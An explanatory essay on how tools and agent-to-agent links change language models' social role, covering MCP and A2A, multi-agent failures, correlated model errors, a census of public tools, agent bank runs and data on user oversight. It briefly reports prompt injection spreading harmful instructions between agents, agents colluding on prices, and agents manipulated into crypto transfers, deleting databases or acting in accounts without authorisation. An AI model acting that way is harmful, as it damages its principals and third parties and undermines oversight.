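# From chatbots to connected agents: how tools and links to other agents change the social role of language models

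## What changes when a language model gets tools and meets other agents

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of human writing, that produces text in reply to text. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, which only converses with a person, who decides what to do with its answers. Since about 2023, developers have also been connecting language models to other software tools, so that a model's output can search a database, change a file, send a message or pay a bill. An AI agent is a language model that uses such tools repeatedly to pursue a goal and takes some steps without a person's approval. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal.

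Tools and links to other agents change a language model's social role as well as its technical abilities. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can itself make a purchase, publish a post or alter a record, and the result affects people who never used the system. Agents also meet agents that work for somebody else. The outcome then depends on how the systems interact, which testing each one alone will not reveal.

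### The agent loop

An agent still only produces text, but that text can make other programs act. The philosopher Seth Lazar explains how in *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024), an essay on the social effects of these systems. People write text that makes one program call another, and a model that reproduces human writing well can learn to write those calls too. For instance, a model that tends to make arithmetic mistakes can write a request to a calculator and continue from the answer.

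Developers turn this ability into an agent by putting it in a loop:

1. Software around the model assembles a text that contains the goal, any standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs (search for bicycles, under £200, within five kilometres).
3. Other software checks the request and executes it. The model runs nothing itself.
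4. The result, perhaps twelve listings or an error message, goes back into the text.
5. The model processes the lengthened text and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

The loop repeats until the model produces its answer or the surrounding software reaches a limit on time or cost. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the field, traces the methods behind this loop. ReAct alternated written reasoning with actions and their results. Toolformer trained a model to recognize which tool calls are useful and when to make them. Reflexion gave a model written comments on its failed attempts to use in later ones.

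Zhu and Cai write the arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model and H is the harness, which is all the software that manages the model's instructions, memory, tools, passwords and approval prompts. E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates the task. The notation is useful because people often credit the model with properties of the other three. A model's authority to act, for example, doesn't depend on its ability, so even a weak model may have the password to a bank account. The tools and permissions in the harness determine what an agent can do, which is called its action space. Performance depends on the harness too. The SWE-agent paper, on a programming agent, found that the design of the commands and feedback offered to the model materially changed how the model worked.

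### Standards for tools and for other agents

For some years, connecting a model to an outside service usually required code written for that pairing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaced much of that work with a common format. In MCP, a program called a server offers tools. The agent's software requests a list of these tools and receives each one's name, usually a plain-language description, and a formal specification of the inputs it accepts. The software then passes the list to the model. When the model produces a tool call, the software forwards it to the server, which returns a result or an error.

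The official Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on the conversation. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications show the inputs before sending them, but it words this as "should", which in technical standards marks advice, rather than "must", which marks an obligation. The protocol leaves the design of the user's controls to whoever builds the application. Servers, however, must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls.

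Under a 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, which the project calls its largest since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol keeps no memory of a session, so the model has to supply the missing context. In one example, the server creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to repeat in every later call. This design makes large deployments simpler to run, but the model is now partly responsible for keeping track of a half-finished purchase.

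Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, instead connects an agent to another agent, which may ask questions back, take an hour to do the work or turn it down. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card is a file, normally at a fixed web address, that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how callers can prove their identity. A message carries text or data. A task is a unit of work with a number, a history and a current state, such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected". An artifact is whatever the task produces. The agent that delegates a task sees only these objects, not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plans.

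The two standards work together. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates this with an imagined car repair shop, where the mechanic agent uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a component is in stock. Both standards now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. According to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and Huawei uses it to let its operating system's built-in assistant hand long tasks to agents inside separate apps. The foundation promotes the standard, so its figures are evidence of adoption but not much evidence of how well the handovers work.

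Agents that are compatible with each other are not necessarily trustworthy. Since March 2026, agent cards have been able to carry a cryptographic signature, which lets a recipient verify who issued the card but not whether the agent is competent or honest. Zhu and Cai make the same point about both standards. In the research they reviewed, they found stronger evidence that agents' reach had grown than evidence that anyone could verify agents' work, limit their authority or repair their mistakes.

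### One bicycle, bought three ways

Suppose a student needs a used bicycle and can spend £200. She tells a chatbot about an advertisement for a ten-year-old commuter model priced at £190, and it suggests that £150 would be fair. She can then ask a friend, inspect the chain, offer £160 or drop the idea, so if the chatbot has mixed up two models, there are several chances to catch the mistake before she pays. The chatbot influences the seller only through what the student decides to offer, but if most buyers in town consult the same chatbot, sellers will keep hearing the same price.

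Now she tells an agent to buy a sound commuter bicycle for no more than £200. The agent can search a second-hand site, open listings and pay from her account. Its search returns twelve bicycles. The model requests details of three, discards one with a dented frame and produces a payment call for another at £170. The student set the goal and the price limit, but the model chose the bicycle using its interpretation of "sound". She can still refuse the purchase if the harness's developer put an approval prompt before the payment. If she has switched such prompts off, her only protections are her card limit, the site's checks and its refund policy.

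Zhu and Cai treat this as a scale of delegated authority that runs from recommending an action, to taking reversible actions with approval, to acting directly. They also insist on distinguishing the people an action affects from those who delegated it. In this case, the affected person might be another buyer who had arranged to see the bicycle on Saturday. He never dealt with the agent, received no notice from it, and has no obvious person to complain to.

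Finally, let the seller have an agent as well. Its card advertises that it negotiates sales of used goods. The student's agent opens a task with an offer of £140. The seller's agent answers with £180 and marks the task "input required". After a few more messages the two settle on £165, the record of the agreement becomes the task's artifact, and the student's agent pays. (Payment between agents has acquired standards of its own, which add proof that the buyer authorised the sum.)

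Control is now split. Each principal set a limit, and their agents reached the price in an exchange that neither principal followed. The student can halt her agent and the seller can halt his, but neither can inspect the other side's instructions, because A2A is designed to keep them hidden. Her agent can ask to cancel the task while it is running, but once the task is complete, a request to cancel produces an error, and reversing the sale depends on the site's rules and the law. More people are affected too. If the site displays recent sales, £165 becomes evidence of the going rate for the next pair of agents and for people who still haggle for themselves.

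### How groups of agents fail

With thousands of such sales, the going rate for commuter bicycles becomes a collective outcome, a result that many agents produce together and none of them chose alone. Even simple software can produce one. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon, each adjusting its price in response to the other, offered a biology textbook for $24 million, although both followed their rules correctly and neither seller wanted that price.

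The case appears in a footnote to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the source of much of the field's vocabulary. The report sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe only if everybody uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case by giving one model extra training on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes without the extra training, and in 31 of 40 with it. This shows that two agents can fail to coordinate even when each follows a reasonable rule. Because the researchers built the conflict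 into the experiment, the results don't measure how often agents will miscoordinate in practice.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with different goals where another arrangement would have made at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In one hypothetical example, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This is slightly more convenient for one user, but if everyone in town did it, restaurants would be filled with unused bookings and diners would have nowhere to eat. The report also cites a test called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result should not be assumed to hold for current ones.

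Agents can also collude, cooperating at someone else's expense. In 2017 German petrol stations began to adopt software that adjusts prices automatically. Economists who studied the change found that margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and could respond to each other, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The software was far simpler than a language model, and the economists inferred collusion from the margins without observing any agreement. This is partly why the case is awkward for regulators. Competition law usually targets firms that conspire, but these higher prices may have come from programs that separately learned that undercutting was unprofitable.

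These failures call for different remedies. Agents with a common goal have no reason to mislead each other, so one can announce its plan and the rest can follow. Better communication and more capable models should therefore make miscoordination rarer. Hammond and colleagues do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, which may get worse as models improve, because these failures come from the agents' goals. For example, a more capable booking assistant would just take the tables faster. Making each agent perfectly faithful to its principal would not solve this either, since the principals want incompatible things. And a channel such as A2A, which lets two cars agree on who gives way, could also let two sellers' agents agree on a price.

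### Why copies of one model err together

A crowd of people can often estimate a price better than most of its members, because their errors differ and partly cancel. A crowd of agents has this advantage only if the agents' errors are independent, and many agents' errors will not be. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so large numbers of agents run on the same few models. Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its output. Different instructions and some built-in randomness vary what the copies write, but every copy has the same gaps and biases from training. If a model overvalues a certain brand of bicycle, a thousand students' agents running on it will bid for the same listings.

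How much this costs is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let ρ be the correlation between two forecasters' errors, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. If every pair of N forecasters has the same ρ and their errors are equally large, then averaging all N is worth only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports experiments in which agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. Agents on the same model had an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. For agents on different models, the correlation was about 0.40, and ten were equivalent to 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/ρ. That limit is about 1.5 for copies of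 one model and 2.5 for a mix of models. The market of ten copies got 67.6% of its answers right, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The gap is within the margin of error, so the market probably did not reduce accuracy, but it did not improve it either.

Choosing a different supplier gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made strongly correlated errors on 568 forecasting questions, with coefficients between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests three causes, which it did not test against each other: the companies train on much of the same internet text, tune their models on human ratings in similar ways, and use similar basic designs. The coefficients also overstate how alike the models are, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. Even people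 forecasting independently would show some correlation on this measure.

A better guide is how often two models give the same wrong answer when several wrong answers are available. On one collection of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated financial markets, where two strong models from rival companies behaved more alike than two weak ones from a single company. If this holds outside the laboratory, competition that pushes everyone towards the best available models will also make their mistakes more similar.

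Whether similarity is a problem depends on the task. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes situations where agents need to match from those where they need to differ. Copies of one model would have had little trouble in the ambulance test, because they would all have pulled over to the same side. Agents need to differ in the minority game, a standard puzzle in which players repeatedly pick one of two options and those who pick the less popular one win, like drivers who choose the emptier of two roads. If identical players all reason their way to the same option, they all lose. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) applies this game to language models and examines whether the advantage of a better model disappears once most players have it, though its measurements so far come from a pilot with 11 agents and one pair of models.

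Shared weaknesses also matter for security. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, such as in a listing or an email, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Wording that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on the others. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation with up to a million agents in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions from agent to agent through ordinary exchanges.

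### Whether these systems are social actors

Scholars disagree about whether the natural description of the bicycle sale, as two agents striking a bargain, is accurate and whether it does harm.

In 2024, Lazar expected language models to have their greater social effects as the "executive centre" of systems that use tools, and he named companions, the competition for people's attention and everyday computing as the areas that would change most. His best argument concerns how developers train models to behave well. They train chatbots partly by having people compare two replies and rewarding the preferred one. This works well because the raters judge the text itself, which is what the training is meant to shape. An agent also takes actions, whose consequences appear later and elsewhere, and a rater looking at a payment request cannot see that a buyer lost a bicycle as a result. Lazar therefore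 thinks a chatbot's good behaviour gives limited assurance about an agent built from it. He does see one advantage over older software, which is that the models handle moral concepts fluently, so people can instruct them to pursue a goal only if the downsides are reasonable and to ask when in doubt.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, argues that the debate starts from the wrong picture. It describes a large model as primarily a way for people to draw on what others have recorded, and groups it with writing, print, markets and state bureaucracies. The chatbot's £150 figure supports this view, because it distils what many people wrote about bicycles rather than an opinion the machine formed. Market prices also condense scattered knowledge and coordinate strangers, and we can explain their power without supposing that the market has intentions.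 One could object that a library doesn't act on the information it holds, and that the comparison explains where a model's answers come from better than it explains a sequence of tool calls. But bureaucracies grant permits and levy fines, often by rules that no single official chose, so the comparison covers more of what a model does with tools than it first appears to.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to the word "agent". Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people grant one another, one that comes with being answerable for what one does, rather than a property that a newer model could have more of. People already differ over whether to treat the same chatbot as an agent, which would be odd if they were simply observing a property of the program. Timaite and Castelle propose everyday tests, such as whether you would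 blame the agent for a failure, whether the blame would have any point, and whether you would give it a gift and expect one in return. Their practical worry is "agency washing", in which a company presents its product as an independent actor so that the software gets blamed for failures. They favour licensing, and cite California, which has permitted self-driving cars to operate within set limits and has also withdrawn permission.

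An emptied bank account is empty whoever is blamed, and researchers can measure what these systems do without settling what they are. Both points are fair replies to Timaite and Castelle, but they leave most of the argument intact, because it targets the inference from "the agent did it" to "the company did not". The argument also doesn't depend on the systems being weak, and it would apply with more force to an agent that bargained very well.

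The positions therefore conflict less than their wording suggests. Lazar predicts where the effects will come from, and evidence from deployed agents can support or weaken that prediction. Farrell and colleagues propose a way of explaining the effects, and Timaite and Castelle propose a rule about who must be held accountable for them. If the student's agent pays £165 for a stolen bicycle, one can hold that the tools made the mistake possible, that the model learned what an honest listing looks like from other people's writing, and that a person or a company owes the refund.

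## What agents are connected to: 177,000 public tools

An agent can do only what its tools allow, so counting the available tools gives a first idea of what agents might be doing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 MCP servers and was the largest such count when it came out in March 2026. Developers published the tools between November 2024, when MCP appeared, and February 2026. Merlin Stein, who works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, proposes that governments use such counts to notice new uses of agents early.

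Public tools can appear well before the matching commercial features. In December 2024, for example, a developer posted an unofficial Google Calendar tool on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its Claude chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

### How Stein found and sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server", then added the entries from the server directory Smithery and from two lists that developers maintain. This produced 73,338 candidates, many of them duplicates, documentation or unrelated code. Stein used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify the real servers from the projects' descriptions and extract the name and purpose of each tool. Stein also dropped projects with no GitHub stars and servers that did not clearly define their tools.

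The same model then put every tool into one of three groups. Perception tools let an agent access and read data. Reasoning tools help it analyse data, plan or keep notes. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. In the bicycle purchase, searching the listings is perception, calculating a fair price would be reasoning, and paying is action. The model judged each tool by its name, description and inputs without running it, so the accuracy of the sorting depends on the developers' documentation.

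To check the labels, Stein recruited 14 people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning. Each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers, which is a stricter test than asking whether an answer looks acceptable. They chose the same group as the model 81% of the time. Stein also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7 for the three groups, which is good for a judgement of this kind. Fleiss' kappa measures how well raters agree after allowing for chance, with 0 meaning no better than guessing and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

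To find out what work each tool supports and how much is at stake in it, Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes 18,796 tasks. That list is too long for a model to process at once, so the model chose one of 12 broad fields, then a group of tasks within that field, and finally a single task, considering about 92 options in all. The later choices were less reliable than the first, so Stein's main results on types of work use the 12 fields.

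The measure of stakes comes from an O\*NET survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100, and Stein counts a tool as low-stakes if the occupation it supports scores below 50 and high-stakes if that occupation scores above 75. The score applies to the whole occupation, but a tool may do only a small part of the work. For example, Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions. The scale also classes a tool for grading students in bulk as low-stakes, though the stakes might be high for the students.

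### What the tools do

The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026. To estimate how much developers use them, Stein counted downloads from NPM and PyPI, the standard online libraries of ready-made code for the programming languages JavaScript and Python. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers that provide these tools to download figures. Those servers' total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million over the same period.

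By this measure, action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, such as PayPal and Google, the share rose more steeply, from 21% to 71%. Of the published tools, 51% are for perception (reading) and only 36% are for action, but the action tools are concentrated on the servers that people install most.

Software and other information technology work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of the downloads. Technology tasks made up only about half of the conversations in an earlier study of the Claude chatbot, so people were asking chatbots for help with a wider range of work than they were equipping agents to do.

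Most action tools support medium-stakes jobs such as administering computer systems. Finance is the exception, with far more action tools than its high stakes would predict. Stein also found a few servers for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents. Overall, though, an occupation's stakes explain only about 3% of the variation in how many action tools it has.

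About half of the downloads came from the United States and a fifth from Western Europe. China's share is 5% in one part of the study and 11% in another, but neither figure is a good measure of Chinese use. Stein located downloads by internet address, using data only from PyPI, whose users are mostly Western, and this data existed for only 528 servers.

AI programming agents also helped to write a growing share of the tools. Stein looked for traces of these agents in each project's first 30 days, such as an agent's name among the co-authors or a settings file for one. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the main agent used in 69% of all the servers that agents had helped to write.

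The 62% includes servers that a person designed and for which an agent wrote only a few lines. It misses servers whose code somebody copied from a chatbot, because copying leaves no trace in the project's history. Still, the trend shows that the supply of tools depends less and less on how fast people can program. When an agent helps to write a tool, every agent that later installs it can do more, and Stein warns that tools may multiply faster than people can oversee them. Agents may also learn to write a tool for a single task and then discard it. Those tools would never appear in a public directory, so counts like this one would stop being useful.

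### Why general-purpose tools widen the action space most

Some tools work only in one setting, such as a single company's service. Others give access to an open environment, such as the whole web or everything on a computer. Stein labels these narrow-purpose and general-purpose, and gives examples of each:

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow-purpose** | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
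| **General-purpose** | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

A narrow action tool lets an agent take one kind of action. For example, a tool for messaging sellers on one second-hand site only lets the student's agent message those sellers. With control of a browser, the agent can do almost everything she could do online. It can message sellers on any site, pay through any account she is logged in to, change her passwords or cancel her phone contract, even though nobody built a tool for any of these.

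This also makes permissions harder to set. The student could forbid a payment tool by name, but the ban would do little if the agent could still open her bank's website. Browser use has to be checked click by click, and Stein expects such reviews to become arduous as these tools spread. The study suggests that permissions could instead depend on what the agent is doing with the tool, so that a person would have to prove their identity before a large transfer or a legal registration. Browser use also creates a problem for websites, because an agent that clicks through pages is hard to tell from a person. Large numbers of agents could flood a government service designed for human visitors.

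General-purpose tools make up only 14% of the tools in the study, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. Of those downloads, 94% were for servers that can act as well as read. Perception tools, by contrast, are nearly all narrow. Agents therefore have the most power to act in the settings that are hardest to control. The labels behind these figures are less certain than the others. Six validators agreed with the model's labels 72% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3, evidently because people find it hard to distinguish narrow tools from general ones.

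### What downloads cannot show

A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not whether an agent called any of its tools or whether the calls succeeded. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a server with 20 action tools and 5 perception tools adds 20 uses to the first group and 5 to the second, even if the agent only ever reads data. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence of what developers equip their agents to do, but weaker evidence of what the agents did.

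Just 13 servers account for 79% of NPM downloads, so mislabeling one or two of them could noticeably shift the totals.

Download counts miss much of the use of tools, because companies build private tools for their own agents and many servers run remotely, so nobody needs to install them. The data also tilts towards software work, because a programmer who sets up an agent on a new virtual machine adds to the count, while a person who switches on a ready-made connector in a chatbot usually does not. Stein found that technology tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of use in records from Smithery, which include remote servers. The gap is wider for consumer products. In a study of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, computing and mathematical occupations accounted for about 30% of queries, compared with 92% of tool downloads in Stein's data.

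Download counts also don't show what people use a general-purpose tool for. One person may install a browser tool to test a website and another to do the weekly shopping, and the two downloads look the same in the data. As general-purpose tools spread, download counts will be a worse measure of which parts of the economy agents have entered.

### Tracking payment tools for financial regulators

Despite these limits, counting public tools takes little time and few resources. The UK's financial authorities took part in a trial of this method, as part of a continuing collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Among other things, the regulators worried that agents would make risky payments, for example in cryptocurrency, on a large scale, with less oversight and fewer ways to reverse a mistake.

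Stein had the language model rate how much each server lets an agent do with money. Servers with no payment functions got the lowest rating. The ratings in between went to servers that only show information such as past invoices, servers that create a payment request for somebody else to complete, and servers that pay through a company such as Stripe. The highest rating went to servers that give an agent direct control of a payment, as with a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the agent holds. Six validators agreed with the model's ratings 83% of the time.

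Servers that can execute payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein noticed a trend towards direct payments in cryptocurrency. This growth of about 34-fold is close to that of public tools of all kinds, so it doesn't show that developers favoured payment tools. The totals also don't measure how many purchases were completed.

Tool counts are useful to regulators mainly because they show changes early. A tool for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Surveys of financial firms take months or years to detect such a change. Stein therefore recommends using tool counts to decide which companies to interview and what usage data to ask for.

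### How an agent bank run would work

Regulators also worry about what would happen if many agents used banking tools at the same moment. A bank keeps only a small part of its deposits in cash and lends or invests the rest, so it cannot repay everybody at once. In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw because they fear that those who wait will lose money. Stein mentions the possibility of "agent bank runs", in which automated withdrawals leave a bank short of cash. The mechanism would go roughly like this:

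1. Many depositors give agents standing permission to move their cash between accounts.
2. The agents monitor interest rates and news, and pick up the same signal, such as a better rate elsewhere or a report that a bank is in trouble.
3. Because many of the agents run on the same few models, a large share of them respond in the same way. A false report could have this effect as easily as a true one.
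4. Each agent orders a transfer immediately. Nobody has to notice the news, think it over and find time to log in, so the withdrawals no longer spread out over hours or days.
5. The bank runs down its cash and has to borrow or sell investments in a hurry, perhaps at a loss.
6. The losses and the withdrawals become a fresh signal, and more agents move their principals' money.

The agents in this sequence may together bring down a bank that would have survived if they had waited, even if none of them malfunctions and each protects its own principal. Deposit insurance gives people less reason to pull their money out of a failing bank, but it does not stop an agent from moving money to an account with a better rate.

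Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described this danger in a speech in Milan in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr said agents might move deposits automatically when they detected a difference in yields or signs of strain, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports the warning that a run could take only minutes. Barr's proposed safeguards include verifying that a customer has agreed to each action and technically limiting what an agent can do.

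Agents could also drain banks' deposits more slowly, without a panic. *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, raised this possibility in September 2026. American current accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. Banks rely on these low-interest deposits to make loans, and they keep them largely because most customers never move their money. If every household had an agent looking for the best return, banks could lose much of that funding even if nobody doubted that they were sound.

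Both versions depend on people handing over control of their savings. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, gives technical obstacles and depositors' inertia as reasons not to expect a mass withdrawal soon. The point about inertia is fair but may not hold for long, because an agent with standing permission removes the effort of each transfer. Customers would have to make an effort only once, when they set up the agent.

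Stein describes the structural risks of agents, including bank runs, as "mostly theoretical" and says they have not yet materialised. In a speech eight months later, Barr was still warning about what could happen, and he noted that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. He did report one observation from practice, that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation. That is evidence of a permissions problem, but not of agents withdrawing money together. To judge how close a run might be, regulators would need to know what share of transactions agents make, how often those transactions coincide, and at what level they become dangerous. Stein calls for research on all three because a count of public tools does not measure them.

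### How a tool turns a weakness into a loss

Single agents have already caused losses through misuse or mistakes, because their tools let them do more than give a wrong answer. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and others in which agents mistakenly deleted a company's live database or exposed patient records.

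In October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a much larger theft that involved one of the company's internal AI tools. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* attributes the attack to North Korea and summarises the company's first report on it. The operation began in June. The attackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and they eventually drained the funds through a third engineer's. On 20 October, shortly before the theft, they used the AI tool to help them reach two more engineers' machines.

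Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the incident was new because the victim, rather than the attacker, had AI. The other steps, such as a fake recruiter, reused login details and an overly broad permission, were familiar, and Segal said that "None of it required a model". Security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models, but Segal thinks few have asked what hackers can do with the AI tools that companies give their own staff. Segal calls this the first large incident to raise that question publicly.

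Segal's account also limits how much of the loss one can blame on AI, because the tool helped the attackers move between computers, which they might have managed another way. But companies install such tools because they can reach systems and get work done quickly, and an intruder who takes control of one gets the same reach. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers, as Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. A count of public servers would not have included this tool, because it was internal.

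## How much people let agents do on their own

Unlike a count of published tools, usage records can show which calls agents make, how long they work before somebody steps in and whether a person approves each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 with the company's Claude models.

### What Anthropic could see

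Anthropic combined two sources of data. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface (API), through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude. The sample covers many kinds of agent. Anthropic could examine a single call, such as a request to send an email, with its accompanying instructions and conversation, but could not reliably link calls to follow an agent through a whole job. The second source is Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but people use the product overwhelmingly for software work.

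Anthropic could time Claude Code directly. For the API calls, it used a Claude model to estimate whether a person was involved, whether the action could be undone, and how risky and independent the agent's behaviour was. Staff couldn't read the underlying records because of privacy rules, so they checked these estimates against internal data where they could.

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API calls, well below the 90% Stein found in tool downloads. No other field accounts for more than a few percent. The sample counts calls rather than agents, so a programming agent that makes 200 file edits counts for far more than an agent that books a table in three calls.

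These are also one company's figures about its own products, and outsiders can rarely produce their own. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most data on real use. It describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude data, though Anthropic ran the data collection.

### Most turns last under a minute

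A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The growth in autonomy by this measure therefore comes from a small group of ambitious uses.

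The length of a turn is a crude measure of delegation, since a faster model shortens a turn even when the user delegates just as much. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

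Agents took about 10 actions per user prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. The number rose with the user's expertise, from about 5 for apparent novices to about 12 for experts. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. People who can specify a job precisely seem able to hand over more of it at once.

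Anthropic left out non-interactive sessions, in which the agent runs without a back-and-forth with a user, although they make up a substantial share of activity. The 70% figure therefore describes only people who were present and giving instructions.

### Why approvals and interruptions rise together

When Anthropic collected its data for the February study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

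The two figures are consistent because approving and interrupting are alternative ways to supervise. Suppose the student from the earlier example approves every message her agent sends to a bicycle seller. She can reject a bad offer before it goes out, so she rarely needs to stop the agent. Once she lets it negotiate without her approval, she has to watch the exchange and step in if it starts bargaining for a bicycle with no brakes. She now approves fewer messages and interrupts more often, though she may care about the result as much as before.

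Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring their agents. It also suggests that these users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Average rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they do not show whether the people who approve everything are the same people who interrupt. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

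The reasons people give for intervening suggest that they mostly intervene to steer the work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of these, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

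Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stops more often than people interrupt it. In about a third of these stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for confirmation before an action. Stopping helps only if it happens at the right moments, which Anthropic says it cannot guarantee.

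### What a person's approval is worth

Later evidence casts doubt on whether approving each action is the stricter form of supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they read some requests more critically than others.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

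The testers risked nothing of their own, so developers working on real projects might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. Still, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with people clicking through repeated warnings.

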